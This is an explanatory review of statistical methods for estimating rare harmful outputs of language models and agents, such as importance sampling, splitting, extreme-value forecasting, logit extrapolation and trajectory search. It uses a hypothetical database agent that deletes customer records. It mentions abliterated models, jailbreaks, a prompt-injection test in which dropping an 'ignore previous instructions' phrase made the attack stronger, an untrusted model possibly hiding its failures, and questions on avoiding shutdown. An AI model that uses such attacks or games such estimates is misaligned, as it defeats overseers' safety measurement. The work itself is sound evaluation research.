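
Suppose the company starts 100 runs of the database agent, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first checkpoint, two runs have chosen to match customers by surname and postcode, and 98 have chosen email addresses. The company then continues 50 copies from each group. Each surname copy has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each email copy has a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196. If 20 of the 50 surname copies delete real customers' records and no other run does, the estimated probability of deletion is 20 × 0.0004, or 0.8%.

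Without splitting, only two runs would have tested what happens after the risky choice, and the measured rate of harm could only have been 0, 1 or 2%. But splitting does not improve the estimate of how often the agent makes that choice, which still comes from two runs out of 100 and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 7%. If the true probability is 2%, there was also a 13% chance that none of the 100 runs would make the choice, leaving nothing to copy. Splitting is also harder with an agent, because copying a partial run means copying the database and everything else the agent has changed.

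Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups. Copies share the weight of their group, so copying never changes a group's total. Bad groups do make the estimate less precise. Ideally, the software would group partial answers by their true probability of ending in harm, but nobody knows that probability. A toxicity score for the text so far can serve as a substitute, but it is not very informative early in a story. The researchers therefore first group partial answers by the model's internal activations, which can contain early signs of what the model will write, and later switch to the score.

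They compared several ways of forming groups on another story opening, in which a girl finds a large cabinet in the living room. Out of about a million ordinary continuations, 1.24 per 100,000 were toxic. They ran each test about 40 times, with 14,336 samples each time. The table gives estimates per 100,000 continuations. Efficiency is the variance of a simple count divided by the variance of the method, so a value of 2 means counting would need twice as many samples for the same precision.

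| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between tests | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, by activations and then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Splitting, by score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Splitting, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

Liu and colleagues give the efficiency only for splitting, but the same formula produces the last two values. On this prompt, both methods that use a proposal did worse than simple counting, and so did splitting with uninformative groups. The best version of splitting was only about twice as efficient as counting, far short of a saving of 10 to 20 times. However, this result comes from one prompt and a tiny model, and the researchers were testing other people's methods against their own.

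The average estimates don't establish which method is most accurate, because the reference count is based on about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a relative error of 28%, and the averages themselves are uncertain by a quarter or more. However, splitting is much more likely to detect that a rare harm exists, even if a single estimate of its rate is poor. The best version of splitting returned zero in only 3% of tests, whereas 14,336 ordinary samples would contain no toxic story 84% of the time.

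They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests with rates of 0.25% to 3.8%, using 1,024 samples and five repetitions. Splitting came closer to the reference counts than the two methods that use proposals. Its estimates varied between repetitions less than half as much as simple counts would have for the request with a rate of 0.25%, but at least as much for the two requests with rates above 2%. Five repetitions are very few, but the pattern makes sense because counting already works well when a thousand samples contain dozens of harmful answers.

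Splitting had a clearer advantage in the experiment that widened the definition of toxicity. Because its samples came from the original model, Liu and colleagues could score them again under the new definition. The estimates from the versions that used activations were within 3% of the new count, and the estimate from the version that used only the score was 14% too high.

### Guiding the model word by word

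Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the last method in the table, combines copying with a proposal. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that sampling complete harmful answers correctly requires the right mix of partial answers at every point. An opening that often leads to harm should appear more often than in ordinary text, by an amount that depends on how likely harm is to follow. A learned "twist" function estimates this amount, and the software uses the estimate to guide the next tokens and choose which partial answers to copy.

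A good twist function would come close to the ideal proposal, but learning one requires examples of the harm. If the examples all show one kind of harm, the method can miss other kinds. In the experiment with the widened definition, the method's estimate was 61% too low. For the request with a harm rate of 0.25%, it found no harmful answers in any of the five tests.

The August 2026 preprint *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* shares four of the Weighted Ensemble paper's five authors and proposes a related method. As the title indicates, this method adds intermediate levels to the twist functions. Weighted Ensemble, which followed in October, uses no learned guide and so needs no training.

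Another approach changes complete answers step by step. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study unusual outputs. Yang and colleagues found that it worked for moderately rare events but never reached those with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Small changes may not lead from one text that counts as the event to a very different one that also does.

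### Reaching rare events through levels

Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. It requires a score that rises as an outcome gets closer to the event. If L₁, L₂ and L₃ are increasing levels of the score and L₃ marks the event itself, then:

P(score ≥ L₃) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₃, given ≥ L₂)

A probability of 1 in 1,000 can be split into three factors of 0.1, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each factor reasonably well. The procedure chooses the levels as it runs. It keeps the highest-scoring samples, makes altered copies of them, and rejects any copy that scores below the current level.

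*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to look for rare prompts that lead to extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing resources. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the researchers wanted to estimate the probability that a random prompt leads to at least 20,000 tokens. They started with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest 100 answers had at least 878 tokens each. They made small changes to those 100 prompts until they had 1,000 samples above that level. The longest tenth of these had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth in the next round had at least 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000.

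The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 queries, and that many random prompts would yield only about one such answer on average. The method needs only prompts and responses, so outside evaluators can use it on closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort exceeded the same limit on an estimated 1.3% of random prompts, based on 1,900 queries.

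These percentages depend heavily on what "random prompt" means. Eshra and colleagues generate strings of 40 tokens by a fixed mathematical recipe based on another model's vocabulary, so most are nothing like what a user would write. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the strings. When the researchers based the recipe on a different model, their estimate of how often Qwen3.8-27B gave highly repetitive answers fell from 5.0% to 0.09%. They warn against treating any of these values as deployment rates. Comparing models is more useful, since they can all be given the same prompts.

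The open models always took their most likely next token, so the prompt was the only source of randomness. The two closed models sampled their answers, so a long answer from them may reflect random sampling as well as the prompt, and their estimates combine both effects. Eshra and colleagues compared their method with ordinary counts in four settings, and in each its average estimate fell within the count's 95% interval. They did not check it on much rarer events.

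### Erring on the high or the low side

Parulekar and Liu apply multilevel splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem of estimating the probability of a rare next token. They measure how close the model is to producing the target token by the gap between its score for that token and its highest score for any other token. The event occurs when the gap reaches zero. Because a small change to a text can alter the gap abruptly, they change the model's internal activations instead, which they can do gradually. This requires a statistical description of the activations that normal inputs produce, and errors in that description carry over to the probability estimate.

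The method was tested on models with one, two and four layers, using 256 tokens with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. The reference values come from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which produced the rarest tokens only about four times each. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, so it estimated the probability as exactly zero. An older method, which recombines parts of recorded activations as if they were independent, avoided zeros but overestimated the rarest probabilities. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

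Which method is better depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalised. One standard measure of error, the Itakura–Saito loss, is q/e − ln(q/e) − 1, where q is the true probability and e the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The older method had a lower loss on this measure because it tended to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both directions equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as well on the two-layer model.

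An estimate of zero makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, so they also devised a version that stays finite and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its customer database would have good reason to set that penalty high, since it could lose the database if it missed a harm, while a false alarm would only lead to some extra testing.

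## Forecasting rare behaviour from behaviour that is common

Importance sampling and splitting measure a rare harm by producing examples of it. Researchers can forecast the harm rate without examples from the rare case by measuring behaviour in conditions where the harm is common or nearly so, fitting a trend, and extending it to the conditions of interest. This can save many runs, but it depends on the trend continuing. More runs bring an unbiased estimator closer to the true harm rate, but they don't remove the error in a forecast when the true rate departs from the trend.

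Researchers have extended trends from a few prompts to many, and from a less safe model to a safer one. Their tests, like those in the work on importance sampling, mostly use single replies.

### From a thousand prompts to a million

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test set can produce no harmful answers and still contain prompts with elicitation probabilities of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of prompts grows, and the researchers forecast this rise.

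The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, raising a high threshold by a fixed amount divides the share of values above it by a fixed factor. Jones and colleagues apply this to the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

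ln S ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts.

The theory does not determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably with more computation. Searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the line will hold.

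Suppose the database company collects 999 wordings of its merging instruction and measures how often the agent deletes real customers under each. The worst wording has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth worst has a rate of 1 in 100,000. The usual convention gives the i-th highest of M scores a share of i/(M + 1), so these two wordings represent the worst 1 in 1,000 and the worst 1 in 100. For simplicity, the line here goes through only these two points. A straight line in ψ means that each tenfold increase in the number of wordings multiplies log₁₀ p by the same factor. Here log₁₀ p goes from −5 to −3, so the factor is 0.6.

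| Number of wordings | log₁₀ p | Forecast harm rate of the worst wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 | 0.001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.08 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.65 | 22% |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest score. If the worst wording in the test had a harm rate of 1 in 300, the forecast for 100,000 wordings would be 25%, compared with 2% if the rate were 1 in 3,000. Fitting ten scores reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

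### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. For each prompt, the researchers calculated, without sampling, the probability that the tested model would write one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

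The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so some of the others must have been very far off. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts had smaller average errors, of 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

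The researchers also forecast the chance that the model would produce the harmful sentence at least once if it answered each prompt once. They checked these forecasts on sets of up to 500,000 prompts, but made the larger sets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000.

Angell and colleagues criticise using a fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same dangerous information in other words. Jones and colleagues addressed this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key term. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about three when the highest rate in the test set was used as the forecast. With so few answers per prompt, they could measure only fairly high rates, which left less room for large errors.

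Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role. The model answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* highlights that its forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. However, a forecast is most useful before any test prompt has made the misaligned answer the likelier one. In those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much smaller advantage.

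Angell and colleagues estimated harm rates by importance sampling and used them to forecast worst cases. They used the rates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had versions in both parts, and predicting the results for new requests would be harder.

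Another method uses a few attempts at each harmful request to predict how many requests would succeed after many attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution to the requests' success rates over the few attempts and extrapolates from it.

### Prompts that the line misses

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast of Jones and colleagues holds only if its line stays straight up to the deployment size and the test set includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst results in deployment.

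They tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The risk was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which the researchers chose because the error was large, a forecast for 2,050 prompts based on 250 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

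Random error, by contrast, usually makes the forecast too high. With ten scores and the usual convention, the fitted line tends to overestimate the risk even when the true tail is perfectly straight. This helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Their prompts for each question all came from one model following one set of instructions, so they were probably less varied than real users' prompts.

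In the database example, suppose one wording in 20,000 mentions last month's backup, and the agent always restores it and deletes recent customers. A test of 999 wordings has a 95% chance of missing that wording. Among 100,000 wordings, it would appear about five times, and the highest harm rate would be 100% instead of the forecast 8.3%. Fitting a different curve wouldn't help if the harm rates of ordinary wordings are unrelated to what the agent does when the backup is mentioned.

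A change in the prompts can have the same effect. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of prompts can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases. A dangerous prompt that makes up two in every million prompts barely changes the average but will probably appear in a deployment of a million prompts. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment contained the others, the average squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

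One proposal is to train the model to make its own worst cases easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. The training used the same kinds of attack as the final test, so the result provides little evidence about unexpected attacks.

### Mixing a model with a less safe version

The logit path extrapolation of Pernice and Aranguri keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. They used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an "abliterated" version with the internal direction that produces refusals removed. At each token, the software mixes the scores, or logits, of the two models:

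mixed score = α × original score + (1 − α) × abliterated score

The mixed model is the abliterated model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri measured how often it complied with harmful requests at several values of α. Once the compliance rate fell below about 50%, its logarithm was roughly linear in α. If the mixed model complied in 10% of runs at α = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line to α = 1 would give 0.01% for the original model.

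Such a line is plausible because the log odds between any two candidate tokens after the same text change linearly with α. When one of the tokens is rare, its log odds almost equal its log probability. But compliance depends on many tokens and many possible answers, so the straight line for complete answers is only an empirical observation.

The researchers ran the original model 100,000 times on each of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Among requests where the model never complied in 100 runs, they tried to separate those where it complied at least once in 100,000 runs from those where it never did. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than naive sampling to separate the two groups equally well.

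This saving applies to sorting requests by risk. A method could sort them perfectly and still underestimate every harm rate by a factor of ten. Logit path extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampling drew its answers directly from the abliterated model, without the tuned mixture and early switch that Angell and colleagues developed to control the importance weights.

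A reader objected that the original model and the unsafe version might fail in different ways. Suppose the original model calls a user "numbskull" once in a million runs and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe version often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Mixing in more of the unsafe version makes "numbskull" more common but not "buffoon", so extrapolating back to the original model gives an insult rate of one in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

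The reader also worried that an untrusted model could deliberately raise the score of one failure until it hid the others. The reader suggested limiting how much the mixture can raise any token's probability above its value in the trusted model. With a twofold limit, a token with a probability of 0.001 could rise to at most 0.002. One researcher replied that this was mainly a way to choose a model for importance sampling. The reader largely agreed but thought it might also improve extrapolation. The per-token factors multiply over a long answer, as importance weights do, so a constant limit would achieve little. The reader therefore favoured a limit that varies between tokens, with a cap on the total.

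### Amplify, locate, estimate

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how rare a failure becomes after safety training. In their main example, they trained the open model Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes with a function that always takes the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret.

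The first stage amplifies the failure by reversing the effect of the training. For each possible next token, the software subtracts the trained model's log probability from the base model's to get d. It then adds α × d to the base model's log probability and rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Positive values go beyond the base model and should make the failure more common, so testers don't need a separate unsafe version.

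The second stage finds a good value of α, where failures are common enough to count but not so common that the failure-rate curve has started to flatten. To reduce labelling, the software samples 128 answers at each of several values and measures how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, levels off when nearly every answer is a failure. If the failure accounts for most of the change, the distance roughly tracks the rise in the failure rate. The software chooses the highest α in the last stretch where the distance rises steadily, which was 4.5 in the main example.

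The third stage estimates the rate from 1,024 new answers at that value. A judge labels them, and the share of failures gives one point on the line. The slope comes from the same answers. For each failure, the software calculates how quickly its log probability rises with α, and the average over all failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate. The forecast at another value β is

P(β) = P(α) × exp((β − α) × slope)

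In the main example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed. With an invented slope of 1.6, the forecast would be 1 in 11,000 for the base model and 1 in 55,000 for the trained model. Because the trained model is 5.5 units away, an error of 0.1 in the slope would change its forecast by a factor of 1.7.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 forecasts of failure rates, 29 for short expressions and 12 for complete functions, with direct counts of at least five failures each. Of these forecasts, 37 were within a factor of three of the counted rate. Importance sampling with a tuned proposal was slightly more accurate than ALE on the short expressions, with a typical error of a factor of 1.19 compared with 1.36. It needed about 56,000 labelled answers, while ALE needed about 14,000. ALE also generated many unlabelled answers, which brought its total to about 50,000, similar to that of importance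 sampling.

The researchers also fitted a line to four values of α, as in logit path extrapolation, for 32 of the short-expression rates. With the same number of labels, this method was typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

### Failures that amplification does not reproduce

The complete functions could fail in several ways, and the amplified model did not always fail in the same way as the trained one. The researchers measured the overlap by coverage, the share of failures in the direct count whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures. The table gives five of the 12 results. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count. The reweighted estimate applies importance sampling to ALE's own answers.

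| Task and stage of training | Direct count | ALE | Reweighted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 1 in 8,300 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Reading a data file, step 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| Reading a data file, step 9 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption, earlier | 1 in 256 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Text-pattern search, later | 1 in 5,200 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

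Reweighting gave good estimates when coverage was high, but when coverage was low, the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more. ALE's extrapolation was usually closer because it doesn't require examples of every form of failure, but it still assumes that the unobserved failures follow the same trend.

The data-file task shows why that assumption is risky. Training taught the model to use a safe loading function instead of one that can run malicious code. In the direct counts for steps 8 and 9, every failed run used the safe function but mishandled an error. These runs failed the benchmark's test without showing the security flaw that the training was meant to remove. Amplification mainly reverses the choice of loading function, so ALE's close estimate at step 8 may owe something to luck. Its estimate at step 9 was only an eighth of the direct count.

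Amplifying too far also makes the forecast inaccurate. When the researchers raised α by one unit above the chosen value on the short expressions, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. In one function task, 698 of 1,024 amplified answers failed, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two direct counts by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half the answers fail, but the researchers added this rule after making the direct count for the trained model. Without it, 37 of 43 forecasts would have been within a factor of three.

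### What each forecast depends on

| | Worst of many prompts | Logit path extrapolation | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Highest scores rise steadily with the number of prompts | Log harm rate is straight between two models | Log failure rate keeps the slope measured at one point |
| Separate cause of harm in the tail | Missed if no test prompt triggers it | Missed if the mixed models rarely show it | Missed if it follows a different trend |
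| Change of prompts | Can make the worst case much higher | Requires a new estimate for each prompt | Requires a new estimate for each set of prompts |
| Less safe model fails for other reasons | Not relevant | Can give the wrong slope | Can give the wrong slope |
| Largest direct check | 90,000 separate prompts, using calculated probabilities | 100,000 runs per request, for sorting only | About 200,000 runs for one failure rate |

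ALE has the best direct evidence for an actual failure rate, but that evidence covers only one model and answers of at most 256 tokens. The forecasts for the worst of many prompts cover a wider range of inputs, but their largest checks concern the probability of a fixed sentence. None of these checks extends to the billions of prompts a popular model receives. Replays of deployment traffic are a separate check against real use.

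Logit path extrapolation or ALE could estimate the harm rate for each test prompt, and extreme value theory could then use these estimates to forecast the worst rate among many more prompts. Errors in the estimates would carry over into the forecast, and an error in the highest estimate could change the forecast a lot.

Jones and colleagues also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, using prompts from actual users. The database company could refit its line as employees write new instructions and pause the agent if the forecast rises too far. This would help with gradual changes, but a single unfamiliar instruction could still cause a deletion before the forecast rose.

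## Estimating rare harm over many agent steps

Researchers have tested most of these methods on single replies, but the database agent may take hundreds of actions in one run, and each depends on what the database returned before it. Angell and colleagues define the harm rate for one answer to one fixed request, but importance sampling also works for an agent in principle. If the target and proposal models act in the same environment, the probabilities of the environment's responses appear in both p and q and cancel, so testers don't need to know how likely a tool was to return a particular result. The weight of a trajectory is then the product of p/q over everything the model wrote, which is a problem because that product becomes very long over hundreds of actions.

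### Importance weights over a long run

Suppose each step changes the logarithm of the weight by an independent random amount with variance 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.1, so a typical step raises or lowers the weight by about 10%. After T steps, the variance of the log-weight is 0.01T. If the weights are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is e^(0.01T). The effective sample size, as a share of all runs, is therefore e^(−0.01T).

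| Steps | Useful share of runs | Runs needed to match 1,000 equally weighted runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1,100 |
| 100 | 37% | 2,700 |
| 300 | 5% | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 22 million |

After 1,000 steps, the heaviest runs, about one in 1,300, together carry half the total weight. A test with 100 runs has a 92% chance of including none of them, so its estimate would usually be much too low.

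This calculation covers all runs of the proposal model, but only harmful runs contribute to a harm rate. A nearly ideal proposal would give harmful runs almost equal weights, regardless of their length. To build one, testers would have to know at every step how each possible action changes the chance of harm. The table applies when the weights vary for reasons unrelated to harm, such as differences in how the two models word their plans.

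Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error, met the same problem when they used recorded runs of one agent to predict how another would perform. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of recorded runs needed can double with each extra step. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 does not remove the exponential growth, according to *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). Liu, Bacon and Brunskill show in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that weighting each result only by the choices made before it doesn't always reduce the variance. This weighting makes no difference if harm appears only at the end, because every choice then comes before the result.

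Testers can keep the weights manageable by altering the model for only a few steps. In the database example, the proposal model could choose the matching rule and the target model could do everything else. This works if one known decision causes the harm. If the agent can also delete customers in a way the testers haven't thought of, this approach leads to the under-coverage that Yang and colleagues warn about.

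Some harms build up over many steps, with no single decisive one. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) points out that importance sampling tends to work better for momentary errors, whereas self-driving cars often fail through errors that accumulate. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to an unacceptable state. For example, the database agent might delete old backups one at a time, as its rules allow, until none is left.

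### Copying a run that has changed something

Splitting needs no proposal model, but it needs copies of partial runs. When Liu and colleagues applied it to toxic stories, a partial run was just text, which is easy to copy. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies splitting to simulated networks and requires a simulator that can save its complete state and then continue with fresh randomness. For an agent, an incomplete saved state distorts the estimate, as it does in branch resampling, and if the saved state includes the random number generator's state, all the copies may do the same thing.

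Tools whose answers vary are less of a problem for splitting, provided they vary in the same way during deployment. Replaying one recorded answer to every copy removes this variation, and simulated tools may not reproduce it. Actions that can't be undone are harder. If the agent emails a customer, 50 copies will send 50 emails unless the testers intercept them. *CASEL* (2026), a proposed controller for agents that use tools, classifies actions by reversibility and estimates the expected loss from each one before deciding whether to execute it, try it in a sandbox or ask for approval. Before copying a run, testers could use a similar classification to decide which actions need a sandbox.

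Splitting also needs a score that shows whether a partial run is approaching harm, because a judge that reads only finished trajectories can't identify which partial runs to copy. *SCARCE* (2026) found no natural score of this kind for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, so it learns one from a model's internal activations. Checking only the final state can also miss harm that the agent has since repaired. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* counts a run as unsafe from its first prohibited action, even if the agent later restores everything.

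Researchers can also prepare several stages of a task by hand and test the agent at each one, which takes less compute than copying. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that this milestone method gives less variable estimates than naive sampling but introduces bias. The prepared stages may differ from the situations an agent reaches by itself, which could explain the bias.

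This method can also require millions of tests. For a four-stage task like the one described earlier, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set a limit of one million attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. For 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing within that limit, testers need about 1,200 failed tests if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before, and the tests do not check this assumption.

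### Self-driving cars and falling robots

Two studies from 2018 avoided long products of weights by changing the test conditions instead of the agent's actions. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues put self-driving software on a simulated highway with five other cars. They made dangerous starting positions, speeds and driving styles more common among the other cars, then reweighted the results to match ordinary traffic. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling. They limited how far they could shift each of the simulation's roughly 500 random quantities, partly to keep the weights numerically stable.

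Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a program to predict from the starting conditions whether an agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough training examples, so the researchers trained the predictor on failures of weaker versions from earlier in the agent's training. A typical simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 attempts from random starting poses. With the predictor, the researchers needed about 3,100 times fewer attempts to find a fall, and 198 times fewer to find a crash in a driving simulator.

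Measuring the failure rate was harder than finding one failure. Estimating it to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 attempts for the humanoid instead of 510,000 (34 times fewer) and 750 for the car instead of 11,000 (about 14 times fewer).

The database company could likewise use an older model that deletes customers more often to look for risky wordings of the merging instruction. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the failure probability. If one wording is 100 times as likely to cause a deletion as another that employees use equally often, the company should test it ten times as often. The approach fails if the new model makes mistakes that the old one never made.

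### Searching instead of sampling

Lin and colleagues propose searching for unsafe trajectories rather than waiting for them to appear in a sample. Their program, BOA, explores what an agent could do under fixed conditions, and a judge labels the trajectories.

BOA uses a likelihood budget to exclude trajectories that are too improbable to consider. The cut-off depends on length, because each extra token makes an exact trajectory less likely and a fixed cut-off would exclude nearly all long runs. A trajectory of n tokens is within the budget if its probability is at least ε × L(n), where ε is a small number that the tester chooses. L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens across the agent's generated runs that have at least n tokens.

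BOA searches both within a turn and across turns. Within a turn, it builds a tree of possible messages by extending the agent's message four tokens at a time, with up to ten alternatives at each point. Near the root, it explores many branches. Further along, it generates five short continuations of each branch and favours the branches that seem likely to become unsafe. When a message contains a valid tool call, the environment executes the call, and the result becomes the root of a new tree for the next turn. BOA explores these trees breadth first, covering one turn before moving to the next. It counts malformed tool calls as safe because they never reach the environment.

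The safety score is defined as

S = total probability of safe trajectories in the budget / total probability of all trajectories in the budget

Suppose the search finds three trajectories for the database agent. Two are safe, with probabilities of 6% and 3%, and one deletes real customers, with a probability of 1%. The score is 9/10, or 0.9.

### Tests on four open models

Lin and colleagues used prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky tasks for agents in eight categories. They ran four models on the prompts at temperature 0 and sorted the prompts by whether all, some or none of the models behaved safely. They report choosing six prompts from each category: two where all the models behaved safely, one where none did and three with mixed results. That would make 48 prompts, but they give the total as 72.

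The average safety score was 0.53 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-70B. On the prompts that all four models had handled safely at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.88, so the search found unsafe behaviour that a single run had missed. On the mixed prompts, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.55 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.18. These averages depend on the chosen mix of prompts, so they can't be used to estimate safety in ordinary use.

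A smaller experiment covered seven prompt injections, which are harmful instructions placed in text that the agent reads. One defence told the agent not to follow instructions from outside sources, and the other, a "sandwich", added general safety reminders. The researchers also removed an opening phrase that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions.

| Model | Original attack | With specific defence | With sandwich defence | Attack without opening phrase |
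|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Removing the phrase made the attack more effective on all four models, perhaps because safety training had taught the models to recognise it. With only seven cases, a small difference such as the drop from 0.40 to 0.33 could come from a single case. A score of 1.00 means BOA found no unsafe trajectory, but one may still exist.

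On average, the search took two to six minutes per prompt on Nvidia H100 chips. Llama-3.1-70B generated about 1,100 tokens per prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B generated about 92,900 because it often made invalid tool calls and tried again.

### How much the safety score covers

Lin and colleagues describe the score as the probability that the agent stays safe, but it covers only trajectories inside the budget. In the database example, the score is 0.9, and the three trajectories it covers have a combined probability of 10%. The agent's overall probability of staying safe could be anywhere from 9%, if all other trajectories are unsafe, to 99%, if they are all safe.

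The covered share can also shrink quickly as runs get longer. Suppose every token is a choice between one option with a probability of 90% and another with 10%. L(n) is then 0.82ⁿ, because 0.9² + 0.1² is 0.82. If ε is 0.001, a 100-token run is within the budget when it contains at most seven of the unlikely options, and 21% of runs do. For 1,000 tokens, the limit is 45, but an average run contains 100, so fewer than one run in a billion qualifies. The most predictable runs dominate the average, so L(n) is too high a standard for typical long runs, which is a serious weakness in a method for finding unlikely behaviour.

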